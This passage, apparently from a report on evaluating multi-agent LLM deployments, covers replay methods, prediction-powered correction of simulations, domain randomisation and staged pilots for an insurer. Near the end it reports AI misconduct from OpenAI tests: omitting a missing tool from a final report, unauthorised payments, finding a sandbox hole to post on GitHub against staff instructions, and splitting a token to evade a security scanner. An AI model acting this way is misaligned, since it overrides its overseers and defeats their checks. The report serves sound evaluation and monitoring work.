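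*ReplayRCA* (2026) calls an unedited rerun a "paired placebo" and runs it five times for each edited action. But its replays require an environment that always responds the same way, and it checks that every recorded response recurs exactly, a check that a live mail server would fail. Branching is also expensive, so *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tries to save money by predicting which logged events are worth replaying, though it doesn't yet handle replays that vary by chance.

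These methods mainly explain past failures, but the insurer could adapt them to forecast. It could choose 200 past shifts at random and restore the shared folder, messages and memories from early in each shift. From that point, it could run the old and new versions of the whole team five times each to the end of the shift, 2,000 runs in all. Comparing the old version's reruns with what happened would measure the error from the environment. Comparing the new version with the old one would give the predicted change.

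The restart should come early because the old team's history may lead to situations the new team would never reach. The five reruns of a shift also share a history, so they aren't five independent results. Customers and garages would still need stand-ins, because the insurer can't restart them. Where agents respond mainly to something countable, such as earlier dismissals, a forecast fitted to ordinary group logs may take fewer resources.

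### Correcting a simulation with a few real runs

A simulation with a large error can still be useful if the evaluator can measure that error on a small sample. Suppose the insurer's simulation produces leaks in 12% of 2,000 scenarios. The insurer picks 100 of these scenarios at random and runs them with production agents in the real setting. If the leak rate on those 100 scenarios is 7 points lower in the real runs than in the simulation, the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 12 − 7 = 5%.

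Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues for it. Let x be 1 if a scenario leaks in simulation and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for the real run. With N scenarios and n pairs,

estimate = mean of x over all N + mean of (y − x) over the n pairs

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulation is, because the second mean subtracts whatever x adds to the first. Arawjo's correction for a biased judge uses the same idea.

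To find the variance, imagine that the insurer had real results for all N scenarios. Their mean would have variance Var(y) / N. In fact it has to estimate the average difference from only n of them, which adds a second term:

variance = Var(y) / N + (1 − n/N) × Var(y − x) / n

An estimate from the n real runs alone would have variance Var(y) / n, so the correction is worse than ignoring the simulation whenever Var(y − x) is larger than Var(y).

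That is the case in this example. Suppose the 100 pairs contain 12 simulated leaks and 5 real ones. Var(y) is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Even if all five real leaks happened in scenarios that also leaked in simulation, the two results differ in seven pairs, and Var(y − x) is 0.07 − 0.07² = 0.0651. The 100 real runs give 5% by themselves, and they give it more precisely. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points:

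| Real leaks that also occurred in simulation | Full correction | Real runs alone | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 of 5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The last column comes from a refinement called PPI++, which gives the simulation only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = mean of y over the pairs + w × (mean of x over all N − mean of x over the pairs)

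Setting w to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best value is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. In the first row it is 0.42, which makes the 100 pairs as informative as about 158 real runs. In the second row they are as informative as about 112. But the insurer has to estimate w from the same pairs, and five leaks are too few to do this reliably.

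The full correction works better when the simulation predicts the real runs well. If the simulation had produced six leaks in the 100 pairs, four of them in scenarios that also leaked in reality, the standard error would be 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the real runs alone. The insurer can also simulate each scenario several times and use the average as x, which removes some of the noise at little cost.

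The pairs have to be a random sample. The errors of Seshadri and colleagues' simulated users changed direction with task difficulty. With simulated users like these, an evaluator who ran real tests only on the moderate tasks would correct every estimate downwards, even though estimates for the hardest tasks should go up. The evaluator can choose extra pairs from a difficult group if they calculate a correction for each group and then weight the groups by their share of production.

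Rare incidents remain a problem. Suppose a simulation predicts leaks in 1% of scenarios, and 100 pairs contain two simulated leaks and no real ones. The corrected estimate is then −1%, which is impossible. The insurer would have to use the upper limit of about 3% from its 100 leak-free real runs instead.

### Varying the settings

The insurer may not know how often its mail server times out or how strict a garage will be. Liu and colleagues recommend a technique from robotics called domain randomisation, which chooses new random values for such settings in each simulated run. Roboticists mostly use it in training, so that a robot doesn't learn to rely on one exact amount of friction. An evaluator can use it to test how much a prediction depends on guesses about these settings.

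Suppose the insurer varies the timeout rate between 0% and 20%, and the leak rate rises steadily from 2% to 5%. If 15% of production calls time out, the insurer can expect a leak rate near the upper end of that range, provided the rest of the simulation is right. If half time out, agents might start sending records from their own accounts, which no run in the simulated range would have shown. Liu and colleagues also mention methods that prepare a program for the worst case within stated bounds, but these have the same limit because they guarantee nothing outside those bounds.

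The average over the random runs isn't a forecast either, because it depends on the range the evaluator chose. A wider range is more likely to include the real setting, but it gives a vaguer prediction. Simulated runs may also rarely combine several bad settings. If four settings vary independently, only one run in 625 has all four in their worst fifth.

Randomising also varies only what the designer thought to include. An evaluator who varied the timeouts and difficulty of OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks but gave each agent a sealed environment would never have seen a message board.

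The insurer could use real records to narrow the ranges. It could measure timeouts in last month's logs, then drop settings whose results differ from those of its paired runs. It should keep some more extreme settings as a stress test and report those results separately.

### From broken tools to real customers

A sensible evaluator makes the test more real in stages, and decides beforehand what each stage has to show.

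The cheapest stage adds tool faults (timeouts, incomplete replies and missing permissions) to the simulation. The insurer should measure the leak rate with each fault and check whether agents report it. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a simple version of this test, in which a model gets a task that needs a web search but has no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol left this problem out of its final message ten times as often as Astra did.

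The next option is a staging copy, a working copy of the real applications with fictional customers and no connection to live systems. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of tests. Adding an instruction about when to ask for confirmation cut this to 8.0%. The same instruction cut Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0% but did not reduce its data leaks. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the figures aren't production rates. The insurer could get closer to a production rate by running a random sample of its ordinary claims in the staging copy and using them as the paired runs. The corrected rate would then be an estimate for the staging copy, which still lacks real customers.

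The last stage is limited, monitored use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only at this stage. Staff had told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted them on GitHub, as the task's public instructions asked. In another case, it split an access token in two to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more misconduct than the old safeguards had. But replays don't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a replay without misconduct is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

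The insurer needs a stopping rule before the pilot starts. Suppose it can tolerate leaks in at most 2% of team shifts. About 150 independent shifts without a leak would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. But if the true rate were an acceptable 0.5%, stopping at the first leak would still end the pilot more than half the time. If the rule allowed one leak, the pilot would need 236 shifts, and a team with a true rate of 0.5% would pass 67% of the time.

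| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with tool faults | Leak rates for each fault, including faults worse than any in the logs | Agents hide a failure or work around a restriction |
| Staging copy | A corrected leak rate below 2% with its interval, and proof that agents can't reach live systems | Any contact with a live system |
| Limited use | At most one leak in 236 team shifts, and a monitor that catches planted leaks | A second leak, or a single severe one |

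The records from limited use can supply the openings for the next deployment simulation. But if the insurer changes the model or rewrites a prompt after an incident, it has to start counting shifts again, because the earlier shifts ran on a different configuration.
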